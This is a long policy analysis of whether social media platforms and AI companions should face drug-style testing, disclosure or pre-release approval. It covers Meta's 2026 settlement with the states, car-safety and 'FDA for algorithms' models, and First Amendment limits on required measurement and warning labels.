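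Less than three weeks later, Meta settled with most of the other states, in the second week of a federal trial that had begun in Oakland on 18 August. The company will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. If it pays the full amount, the average annual payment will equal about three days of its 2025 revenue. Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar safety measures, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) says the agreement resolves the claims of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it on 26 August after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

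The deal requires Meta to hire an outside auditor, a condition Biedscheid had refused. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the auditor will get "expansive access to information and resources" and may speak directly to the attorneys general. The auditor and the states will check that Meta makes the promised changes and that they are "working as intended", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. The changes include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and the option of a feed that isn't personalized. Meta agreed to offer that feed a few weeks after a judge had declined to order changes to its algorithm, which supports the argument that settlements can go further than court orders.

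| | Who measures | Who reviews | Who pays | Where results go | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan by Lubin and colleagues | The company and outside researchers | Researchers the court appoints | The company, through the settlement | The court and the public | The judge decides |
| New Mexico order | Meta | The state and any expert it picks | Meta for its reports, the state for its review | A public court file | The state can ask for more relief or penalties |
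| Settlement with the states | Meta and the auditor | The auditor and the states | Meta brings on the auditor | The attorneys general | The states can go back to court |

An audit of whether the changes are "working as intended" could check that the two-hour limit switches on for every teenager's account, or it could measure whether teenagers with the limit sleep more or simply move to TikTok after two hours. Only the second audit needs a comparison group, which Meta could easily create by phasing in each change over several months to users in random order.

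The day before the settlement, the states' lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged young users to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public although very few teenagers had turned it on. An auditor who checked only that the feature existed and worked would have passed it regardless of how many teenagers used it.

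## Whether the comparison with drugs holds

American judges and legislators have borrowed pieces of drug regulation, such as outside audits and prior approval of safety notices, without settling how closely a social media feed resembles a drug. The argument that platforms need similar rules has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The design of a platform harms some users in ways they cannot judge for themselves.
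2. The company holds the evidence about those harms and has reasons not to share it.
3. A design change is a definite thing that researchers can test.
4. Reviewers have a standard of benefit against which to weigh the harm.
5. So the state should require proof before release or, in a weaker version, measurement and outside review.

The claim about a standard of benefit is the weakest of these, and only the demand for proof before release depends on it.

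### Harm that users cannot judge

In *Regulating Social Media Safety*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Howell (2026) argues that platforms do not cause harm the way faulty products do. A small part that comes off a toy is about equally dangerous to any child below a certain age, so the maker can foresee the danger and warn parents. But posts about food may trigger an eating disorder in one person and have no effect on another, and often neither the user nor the company knows beforehand who is vulnerable. Howell concludes that the user and the platform produce the harm together and should share responsibility for it.

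Drugs also harm some people and spare others. Penicillin, for example, can kill a patient who is allergic to it. Regulators respond by requiring trials that record who is harmed and labels that warn those people not to take the drug, rather than by making the patient share the blame. A controlled trial can show who is harmed before anyone understands why some people react badly.

Platforms are also better placed than drug companies to find out who is vulnerable. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, notes that someone who interacts with many dog pictures is a good target for a vet's advertisement. Software that can infer this can probably also identify people who keep watching videos about extreme dieting. Howell is right that banning a feature to protect a vulnerable group takes it away from everyone else, but that objection doesn't apply to measurement.

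It is less clear that users can't judge the harm. A bullied girl knows she is being bullied, and many teenagers blame TikTok for lost sleep. But the girl can't know whether a change in the ranking software made the bullying more likely, because she sees only her own feed. Knowing about a harm also doesn't always help people avoid it. *Regulating Social Media*, a blog post on lessons from other industries, cites research that attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems. A warning label would do little for people with those problems. Researchers still dispute how much platforms contribute to depression, so the premise that platforms cause harm is safest for unwanted contact and lost sleep.

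### Evidence in the company's hands

Companies want to keep their users, so they have some reason to make safe products without being forced. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* makes this point about AI developers. A more troubling objection is that a duty to disclose might stop companies from looking for harm in their products. Meta's own tests and surveys helped New Mexico win its case, and a lawyer at another platform might now advise against running any. A rule that only required companies to share their findings would give an advantage to those that did the least research.

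Drug law requires companies to run trials as well as report the results. A platform rule could likewise name outcomes, such as unwanted sexual advances, that every large company must measure.

Voluntary data sharing has a poor record. Besides the withdrawal of the New York University researchers' accounts, Belli lists two other cases. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Neither company needed anyone's permission to do this. The comparison with drugs is closest in this part of the argument.

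### Whether a design change is one thing

Suzetrigine is the same molecule for every patient, this year and next, while a new ranking formula works on different posts every day and its effects depend on the rest of the app. Endless scrolling may matter little in a feed of a few friends' posts, but a lot in one that software fills with strangers' videos. An app with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible versions, too many to run a long trial on each. According to the R Street Institute article, developers also update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many reviews would be obsolete before they were finished.

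Technology companies already have to specify exactly what differs between two versions of a product to run an A/B test. The FDA requires tests of drug combinations only when there is some reason for concern, as when researchers gave volunteers suzetrigine with omeprazole, and a technology regulator could limit its requirements in the same way.

The objection does show that results go out of date. A 2018 test on teenagers may be a poor guide to the same feature's effects in 2026, when teenagers follow different accounts and watch different things. The FDA has this problem with flu vaccines, because the virus keeps changing. Manufacturers put new strains into the vaccine each year, and the agency approves the update without a new trial of whether it prevents flu. Researchers then measure how well it worked that winter. Platforms change much faster, so their effects would need to be measured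 more often, and a regulator could rely even less on a single approval.

### The missing indication

A drug's indication, the specific use the FDA approves it for, determines which patients the company enrolls in trials and what it measures. It also helps reviewers decide how much harm to accept, since a side effect that is tolerable in a cancer drug would be unacceptable in a hay fever pill.

Social media companies make no claim comparable to a drug maker's. Mosseri presented Facebook's 2018 ranking change as a way to bring people closer together, but he didn't say which people, how much closer, or by when, so no result could have shown that the change had failed. The AI Now Institute has noticed that makers of general-purpose AI systems also seldom claim anything specific enough to test.

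How much people use an app is a possible but imperfect measure of whether it benefits them. People may return to an app because they benefit from it, but they may also use it more than they want to. Suppose users say they would like to spend 50 minutes a day on an app, and a feature raises their average use from 60 minutes to 70. Measured by use, the feature is an improvement, but by the users' own account it has moved them further from what they want.

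A regulator could instead ask users whether their time was well spent. *Regulating Social Media* considers borrowing from the rules for stockbrokers, who must put the customer's interests ahead of their own, but concedes that a user's best interest is harder to define. Most investors want a good return at a risk they can bear, while people may open Facebook for purposes as different as entertainment, following a war and selling furniture.

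Lubin and Gilbert's "do no harm" rule avoids the problem by testing only for harm. This works for a change that makes bullying worse and does nothing else. But almost any feature that lets people talk to each other also lets some of them be cruel. Suppose a million teenagers use a new messaging feature to keep up with friends, and 2,000 of them receive threats through it. If the benefit doesn't count, the feature fails the test, as the telephone would. To let it pass, somebody has to decide how many threats are tolerable, and they will consider the benefit when they decide.

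Tobacco regulators can count benefits and harms in the same unit, years of life. Platforms offer friendship, news and amusement, but their harms include lost sleep and depression. The R Street Institute article argues that no ranking of values such as privacy, safety and accuracy is scientifically correct.

FDA officials have to compare unlike things, such as pain relief and the risk of addiction. But their task is easier than a social media reviewer's because a drug's benefit and harm usually fall on the same patient, who can stop taking it. When Facebook removed reshared posts, users saw less untrustworthy news but also knew less about current events. A reviewer couldn't determine from those two results whether the feed had improved.

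Congress could force companies to state what each feature is for. The AI Now Institute wants something similar for AI, with developers explaining what problem a system addresses and what benefits it offers. Platforms would probably respond as sellers of dietary supplements did, by learning to make vaguer claims. Under a 1994 law, a company needs the FDA's approval to say its herb treats depression, as it would for any drug, but not to say the herb supports a healthy mood.

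Safety features are the exception because companies make claims about them that researchers can test, such as telling parents that a time limit or a parental control protects their children. A regulator could require a controlled trial before a company repeats such a claim in its advertising, much as Congress required of drug makers in 1962. This rule would have applied to Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, but it would cover only a small part of any platform.

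The premise fails for everything else. This is a serious problem for premarket approval, because an official who has to say yes or no must judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It is a much smaller problem for required measurement, because a reviewer can check and publish figures on both without combining them. Lawmakers could also limit particular harms, such as the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who receive sexual advances. They would have to decide how much is tolerable, but they wouldn't need to measure the feed's benefits.

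### From harm to a rule

Approval before release might be the wrong remedy even if all the premises were true, because it delays good products as well as bad ones, as the drug lag showed. The R Street Institute article also warns that every required sign-off gives a technology's opponents another chance to block it.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) offers the best reply. It argues that a company has the most reason to cooperate with a regulator before its product goes on sale, and that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply afterwards. The late confirmatory trials support this.

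Unlike drug companies, platforms can reverse a change within minutes and can start with a small group of users. Suppose a new feature raises the share of teenagers who receive an unwanted sexual advance in a given week from 13% to 14%. Testing it on 100,000 teenagers for four weeks would lead to about 4,000 extra cases. A survey answered by 20,000 teenagers in the test group and 20,000 in a comparison group would probably reveal the rise. If the company instead released the feature to ten million teenagers and nobody noticed the rise for half a year, there would be about 2.6 million extra cases.

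A rule requiring companies to run a limited test and send reviewers the results before full release would therefore prevent nearly all of this harm, even if no official had to approve the release. Reviewers might also get a fixed period to object, as the FDA did under the 1938 Act.

### A feed, an alert and a companion

Many critics of ranking software want platforms to go back to chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. For another 2023 article in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave such feeds to randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 election. People spent much less time on the apps. Those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts, but users of both apps saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

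A regulator with the power of approval would have to decide whether a chronological feed is an improvement, with no agreed benefit to guide it. Instagram could also argue that the feed needs no approval, since it used one until 2016. But a feed that was harmless when people followed a few friends may work differently when they follow hundreds of accounts, and it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. The volunteers who tried the chronological feed were adults, so a legislator who ordered it for teenagers would be requiring something that nobody had tested on them. Required measurement would work better here, because the company could release the feed to a random half of teenagers and publish all the results.

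A new notification scheme is an easier case. Suppose an app wants to replace its separate alerts with one bundle each evening. The change is definite and the company can reverse it. It also comes close to having an indication, because alerts are meant to tell people things they want to know, and researchers can test whether they do. The company's logs of how often teenagers open the app between midnight and 6 a.m. could serve as a surrogate endpoint for lost sleep, though an imperfect one, since a teenager who leaves Instagram at midnight may go to YouTube. The old alerts would continue during a six-month review, so it makes more sense to let the company go ahead within agreed limits. Those limits should cover delays, because an evening bundle could hold back a message from a friend in danger.

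The strongest candidate for approval is an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, added to a social app that children use. It is new, so nobody loses anything they already have while a regulator reviews it. Outsiders would also struggle to check it after release. Belli notes that researchers can study a public feed by collecting what it shows, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so an outside auditor has to persuade users to donate their chats. Companies currently test their own chatbots and decide what counts as harmful. Users may also tell a companion secrets that a company could only guess at from their use of a feed.

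Whether the FDA regulates a product depends heavily on what the seller claims. In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a phone app that doctors prescribe alongside antidepressants. Software marketed as a treatment for depression is a medical device, and its maker has to produce evidence. A companion chatbot that offers only friendship does not have to meet that requirement, even if many of its users are depressed. A legislature could cover such companions by basing the rule on who uses the product instead of what the company says about it. The maker would then have to show, for example, that lonely teenagers were no lonelier after two months with the companion than a comparison group without it. Such a trial could miss rare harms, such as a chatbot encouraging one user in 10,000 to attempt suicide, so the company would need to keep reporting harms after release.

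### Cars, which nobody approves

Car safety offers a different model, which doesn't need an equivalent of a drug's indication (the condition it is approved to treat). American law doesn't require a car to have a proven benefit. After Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, federal officials began setting standards for parts such as brakes and seat belts. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars from dealers to test, publishes crash-test ratings, and can order recalls. Since 1975 it has also kept a record of every fatal crash on public roads.

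| | New drug | New car in the United States | Platform under the car model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The FDA reviews the trials and decides | The maker certifies that it meets the standards | The company certifies that named harms are within limits |
| Proof of benefit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Evidence after sale | Adverse-event reports and medical records | Crash records and tests of cars bought from dealers | A national survey and the company's experiments |
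| Information for the public | The label | Star ratings | Ratings based on users' experiences |
| Remedy | Withdrawal | Recall and free repair | An order to reverse the change |

US traffic deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2012. The 1966 auto safety law was not the only cause, because the rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921, and roads, emergency medicine and drunk-driving laws also improved. Sam Peltzman, the economist who measured the effect of the 1962 drug law, argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Later research has generally found that such behavior cancels only part of the benefit. Cars can also be approved before sale, as European countries require for each new type.

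American car safety regulation depends on manufacturers reporting defects honestly. General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its engineers had known about the problem for about a decade, and the company's compensation fund linked it to 124 deaths. Platforms would be harder to police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy a car and crash it, but researchers who open a test account can see only what a feed recommends, not how it affects large numbers of teenagers. Applying the car model to platforms would therefore require compulsory access to the companies' experiments.

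Ratings might also have less influence on apps than on cars, because a teenager who moves to a safer app leaves her friends behind. The R Street Institute article says that even nutrition labels barely change what people buy, but it overlooks their effect on manufacturers. Many manufacturers removed trans fats from their products when the FDA made them list the amount on the label from 2006. A platform with the worst score for sexual advances might likewise change its product, particularly if advertisers and parents read the scores.

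Scientific American's *We Need Product Safety Regulations for Social Media*, a 2023 opinion article, compares platforms to both cars and medicines. It recommends that Congress first require companies to share information, so that researchers can work out what the safety standards should be. This order makes sense because nobody yet knows what limits would be both achievable and strict enough to matter.

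### An FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Tutt (2017) proposed a federal agency that would approve certain algorithms for release only after their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt argued that some algorithms need an expert regulator because buyers can't easily judge them, it is hard to trace responsibility when they fail, and a few could do grave damage.

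In Tutt's example of a standard for self-driving cars, a company would have to show with 95% confidence that its cars had fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the human rate in 2012. By the rule of three, cars with no fatal crashes would have to cover about 265 million miles to prove this. That would take 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, more than two and a half years. The standard is demanding but clear because it uses an existing measure of safety, and no such measure exists for a social media feed.

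Tutt didn't want every algorithm to need approval, and excluded software that predicts which films people will watch or which soap they will buy, because it isn't necessarily dangerous if it fails. A social media feed is the same kind of software, but the main complaint against it is that it holds attention too well. Tutt also rejected leaving regulation to the states or dividing it among existing agencies. Tutt looked to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, not the FDA, for the new agency's structure.

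The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends approval before sale for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products. The British research body interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature, and it drew its lessons mainly from the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. The report also lists the limits of that system. The FDA judges products for narrow uses, while a foundation model has no single use. Compliance is expensive enough to favor large companies, and regulators come to depend on industry for expertise. It is also not well understood how foundation models lead to harm, as it fairly well is for medical products.

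The AI Now Institute calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks FDA-style rules fit finished applications best, because testers can check whether a product does a particular job. For foundation models, it says that listing every possible harm in advance may be intractable, and suggests that the rules that protect the financial system from collapse may be a better guide. It also asks what would trigger a review. Drug rules apply when a company markets a drug, but almost any large company now uses AI, and if developing a system internally were enough to trigger a review, Walmart would count as an AI company.

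The two institutes' disagreement about foundation models matters less for social media. A feed or a companion in an app for teenagers is a finished application with known users, so the AI Now Institute's reasoning supports testing it. The institute's warning about who gets to define efficacy also applies, since it doesn't want profit or growth to be the main measure.

In May 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing AI models once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Trump issued in June instead led to a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, objects that the framework lacks the FDA's established process,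 public reasons for decisions and right of appeal.

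## Whether free-speech law allows required testing and disclosure

Lawmakers who want to regulate platforms like drug companies face an obstacle that the FDA has rarely faced, the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts apply that protection to companies as well as people, and to government orders to speak as well as orders to keep quiet. A pill isn't speech, so Congress could ban its sale until officials had reviewed the evidence. A social media feed, however, is made up of people's speech, and a company that ranks the posts is doing something like a newspaper editor's job.

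### What the FDA may not stop companies saying

Most of the government's First Amendment defeats over drugs have concerned advertising and promotion. Pharmacists sometimes mix, or "compound", a medicine for a patient who can't take the standard product. In 1997 Congress excused these drugs from FDA approval on condition that pharmacies did not advertise particular ones. The Supreme Court struck down the condition by five votes to four in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). The majority agreed that the approval process was important to protect, but thought the government could protect it without restricting speech, for example by capping how much of a drug a pharmacy could compound.

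In the next big case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court ruled six to three against a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of prescription records. Drug companies buy records of what each doctor prescribes and use them to plan sales visits. The law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Court ruled against Vermont because the law singled out marketers while letting others use the same records.

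In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a salesman for the narcolepsy drug Xyrem. A doctor working with federal investigators had recorded him recommending the drug for uses the FDA had not approved. The court held, by two votes to one, that the government could not prosecute a salesman merely for truthfully promoting a lawful use of a drug. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and the FDA still treats such promotion as evidence that a company is selling a drug for an unapproved use.

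These rulings left in place the requirement to run trials as a condition of selling a product. A company must write reports only if it wants to sell the drug, and courts usually accept compelled speech that is incidental to regulating conduct. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), an appeals court let the FDA treat a saw palmetto extract as a drug that needed approval because its seller wanted to claim that it relieved the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. This reasoning is harder to apply to a social media feed, because a rule about releasing the feed may also be a rule about speech.

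### Three tests

Judges apply one of three main tests to a law that affects speech, and the choice of test often decides the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set them out in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

| Test | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that depend on what the speech says, including most orders to deliver a message | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |
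| Intermediate scrutiny | Most rules on commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, and a rule that advances it without restricting more speech than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | Required disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose, and no undue burden |

The third test comes from a case about a lawyer's advertising. Philip Zauderer of Ohio ran a newspaper advertisement that showed a drawing of the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, and offered to represent women it had injured. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish him for the drawing or the offer but could require him to disclose the costs. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest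 in withholding plain facts about his own terms.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and the majority considered abortion a controversial subject. The Court ruled for the clinics, five to four.

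### Ranking as an editor's choice

In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, because legislators believed the companies were suppressing conservatives. The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Meta, Google and X, sued both states. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, such as private messages. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in protected expression when it arranges other people's posts under its own content standards, and that Texas could not override those choices to balance the debate.

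Kagan's opinion did not address feeds that respond only to what users do, without applying the company's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that such an algorithm might get less First Amendment protection. Many complaints about engagement ranking concern software of this kind, though Facebook's feed combines it with rules on content. Companies that claim a feed as their own speech also risk losing legal immunity for it. About two months after *Moody*, a federal appeals court held that if TikTok's recommendations are TikTok's speech, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts does not cover those recommendations.

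*Moody* did not settle the Florida case. According to Masnick and Gellis, who write for the blog Techdirt, the trial judge refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial. The judge again stressed that the First Amendment protects content moderation.

### California's two reporting laws

Two 2024 rulings bear more directly on required measurement. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required companies to write a report before offering any new feature that children were likely to use. Each report had to consider eight factors, including whether the design might expose children to harmful content, and the company then needed a plan and timeline for reducing the risks. Penalties could reach $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

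In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that the reports were a minor part of a law about children's data, because a company could not write the report without saying which content it thought harmful to children. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the court's objection that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". The court applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked. A federal law copying the European rule at issue in the TikTok Lite case, which also requires a risk assessment before launch, would face the same objection.

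The judges contrasted these reports with a privacy rule that requires companies to count and disclose the requests they receive from customers. They considered those disclosures purely factual, which supports the case for requiring platforms to report numbers.

The other California law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, misinformation and harassment, and how many posts they had acted on in each. The trial judge thought the law passed the *Zauderer* test, since a company only had to describe policies it already had. The appeals court reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had called the law a transparency measure, but the court focused on what companies had to disclose. It reasoned that a report to the state does not propose a sale, and that a company's view of whether a post about campus protests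 counts as hate speech is a political opinion.

The judges suggested narrower rules, such as disclosing a sample of removed posts, without promising to uphold them. They also left open whether a state could require platforms to describe how they enforce their rules without naming categories of content.

The Ninth Circuit has been more receptive to some other rules. In September 2025 it let California restrict personalized feeds for minors whose parents have not consented, at least while the case continues, but blocked a ban on showing them like counts. In March 2026 it ruled on the Design Code again. According to *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the court lifted the block on the rule about estimating users' ages but found the limits on data use and manipulative design too vague. The requirement for risk reports remains blocked.

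### Age checks and parental consent

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court gave states more room to regulate. Texas had required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Most social media posts are different because minors have a right to read them.

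The Sixth Circuit has nevertheless allowed Ohio to limit ordinary social media by requiring a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a panel lifted the order blocking that law on 18 June. Judge Eric Clay called consent a "marginal burden" aimed at children who agree to a platform's terms without supervision, according to the ABA Journal's *Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored by court*. One judge agreed only with the outcome and another dissented, so Clay's reasoning carries less weight than the result.

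NetChoice had beaten similar laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia (CBS News, *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*). In February 2026 a federal judge also blocked a Virginia law that would have limited children to one hour a day on each app by default (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*).

Clay's argument could support a testing rule, because he treated opening an account as a transaction that the state can supervise. But the Ohio law has no reporting requirements for companies.

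### Warning labels

Every drug label carries warnings that the company might prefer to leave out. Free-speech law allows them because they state facts about a particular product and the FDA has reviewed the evidence behind them. Cigarette warnings have met more resistance in court. An appeals court rejected the FDA's first set of picture warnings in 2012, but another court accepted a revised set in 2024 as factual and uncontroversial.

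A Colorado law required social media platforms to tell users under 18 about the effects of social media on their health, with notices after an hour's use in a day or late at night. Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the law on 6 November 2025 in *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025). According to *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025), the judge would not use the *Zauderer* test, and the law failed strict scrutiny.

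Colorado appealed, and 43 other states and the District of Columbia supported it in a brief led by Utah. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) called the warnings "fact-based notices". The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups replied that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). Colorado dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law.

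The trial judge's order therefore remains in place, but no appeals court has ruled on the question. NetChoice is also challenging label laws in Minnesota and California, and on 13 November it announced a suit against New York's (NetChoice, 2026).

Research on social media and depression is so disputed that a general health warning would not easily count as uncontroversial. A label could more safely report a measured result, such as the share of an app's teenage users who received an unwanted sexual advance in the last month. States that want lawful labels therefore have a reason to require measurement first.

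### Five duties, from safest to most exposed

Suppose a platform wants to release a feature that suggests new contacts to teenagers, and Congress worries that the feature will increase sexual advances from strangers. Congress could impose any of five duties, and the rulings so far suggest the following order of legal risk.

Of these requirements, running a test is the safest under the First Amendment. Software divides users into groups and counts what happens to them, which is mostly conduct rather than speech. A company could cite *Sorrell*, in which the justices said that creating information is speech, but that argument would also threaten the rules that require drug trials and financial audits. Requiring a holdout group carries more risk, because the law would force the company to keep showing some users a feed it no longer wants to publish. Congress could reduce that risk by letting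 the company choose which versions to compare and specifying only what it must count.

Requiring companies to give the results to a regulator is nearly as safe legally. Companies already report workplace injuries, pollution and drug side effects to the government, and speech claims against such reports seldom succeed. Courts become wary when officials ask about publishing decisions. Maryland once required news websites to post records of their political advertisements and show them to state inspectors, and in 2019 an appeals court blocked the rule for the newspapers that had sued. Courts would be less suspicious of a required count of sexual advances than of a required count of misleading posts.

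A duty to publish the results is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the company must tell its own customers something unflattering. A requirement to publish a plain figure ought to pass the *Zauderer* test, which two appeals courts applied to the general disclosure rules in the Florida and Texas laws before the Supreme Court vacated their judgments. But a court could read *X Corp.* to exclude from that test any report that doesn't propose a sale. Under strict scrutiny, a judge might ask why the state couldn't survey teenagers itself. The state would have a good answer for A/B tests, because only the company has the results.

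NetChoice also lists a suit against Minnesota's 2024 law, which requires platforms to post the results of their experiments. A ruling in that case would bear on this duty more directly than any ruling on labels. The law is risky to defend because some of the required results concern the quality of content.

The California rulings make it much riskier to require written opinions about harm. A case about "conflict minerals" shows how a court can separate such opinions from facts. A federal rule made companies investigate whether their minerals financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, file a report, and in some cases state that their products had not been found "conflict free". In 2014 an appeals court struck down the required statement because it thought the statement forced companies to confess moral responsibility for the war, but it left the duty to investigate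 and report in place. The audits in the Kids Online Safety Act would be open to a similar challenge if they made a platform judge which posts endanger children.

Of the FDA-style requirements, waiting for approval is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Courts call an official veto over speech before publication a prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state law that required a license for each film, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act quickly, carry the burden of proof, and go to court to keep a film off the screen. FDA review takes months and puts the burden of proof on the company. A fixed waiting period like the one in the 1938 drug law would be shorter, but it would still delay speech. NetChoice argued that the Design Code imposed a prior restraint, but the trial judge didn't need to decide the question.

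Requiring approval might still be lawful for features that express little, such as sharing a child's location with strangers. AI companions are harder to classify. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If other courts agreed, companions would be the easiest social product to put under an approval rule.

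### What Meta could agree to

Meta's settlement with the states includes terms that courts have blocked when legislatures imposed them. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, which the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring, and limit teenagers' daily use, as Virginia's law would have done. Zweifel-Keegan's *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* attributes the difference to the agreement being voluntary.

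A company can give up its own rights in exchange for something it values, as a defendant does in a plea bargain. The Supreme Court held in a 1986 employment case that a judge may approve a settlement with broader terms than the judge could have ordered after a trial. A statute binds companies that never agreed to it, and any of them can sue, whereas in a settlement the company with the best grounds to object has promised not to.

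Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the terms of the Meta settlement went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order" (Colorado Attorney General, *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms*, 2026). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, disputed this, saying his state won more at trial (Gioino, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). New Mexico's judge also ordered hidden like counts, but only after finding that Meta had broken the law, and a court that has found a violation has more room to impose such a requirement than a legislature does.

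Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls the settlement jawboning, which is government pressure on a company to restrict speech that officials could not restrict themselves. He doubts that Meta agreed freely, because it had warned that it might face $1.4 trillion in liability. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a suit claiming that a New York official had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association because of its views. Kosseff also argues that Meta cannot waive the rights of its users, who may have to prove their age and so lose their anonymity.

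The comparison with *Vullo* is weak for most of the agreement, because the states sued openly over deception and compulsive design, and a judge approved the agreement. The comparison is stronger for the terms on content, which cover subjects such as gambling and "risky stunts". The point about users is stronger still, although a user who sued would probably have to show that Meta was acting for the states when it followed the agreement.

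Under the deal, Meta will also withhold about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok, which were not in court, adopt similar limits, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

The outside audit raises few of these problems, because an auditor can find out whether a night-time block helps teenagers sleep without judging any posts. Settlements are therefore a promising but slow way to require measurement. The states first needed years of investigation and a credible threat of a huge verdict. Calvert also notes that Meta's obligations end after ten years.

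### Whether the measures can be neutral

Civil-liberties groups fear that officials will use reports on harm to suppress ideas they dislike. Vera Eidelman of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned after the Design Code ruling that efforts to protect children from supposedly dangerous ideas could block mental health resources and reporting on school shootings or war. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that moderation policies are editorial statements and that forcing a company to publish them invites public pressure to change them.

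That pressure could distort even an accurate measurement. If a law made a platform publish how often teenagers see posts about self-harm, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to hide every post that mentions the subject, including those from teenagers asking for help. The company could do this without any official ordering it to remove anything.

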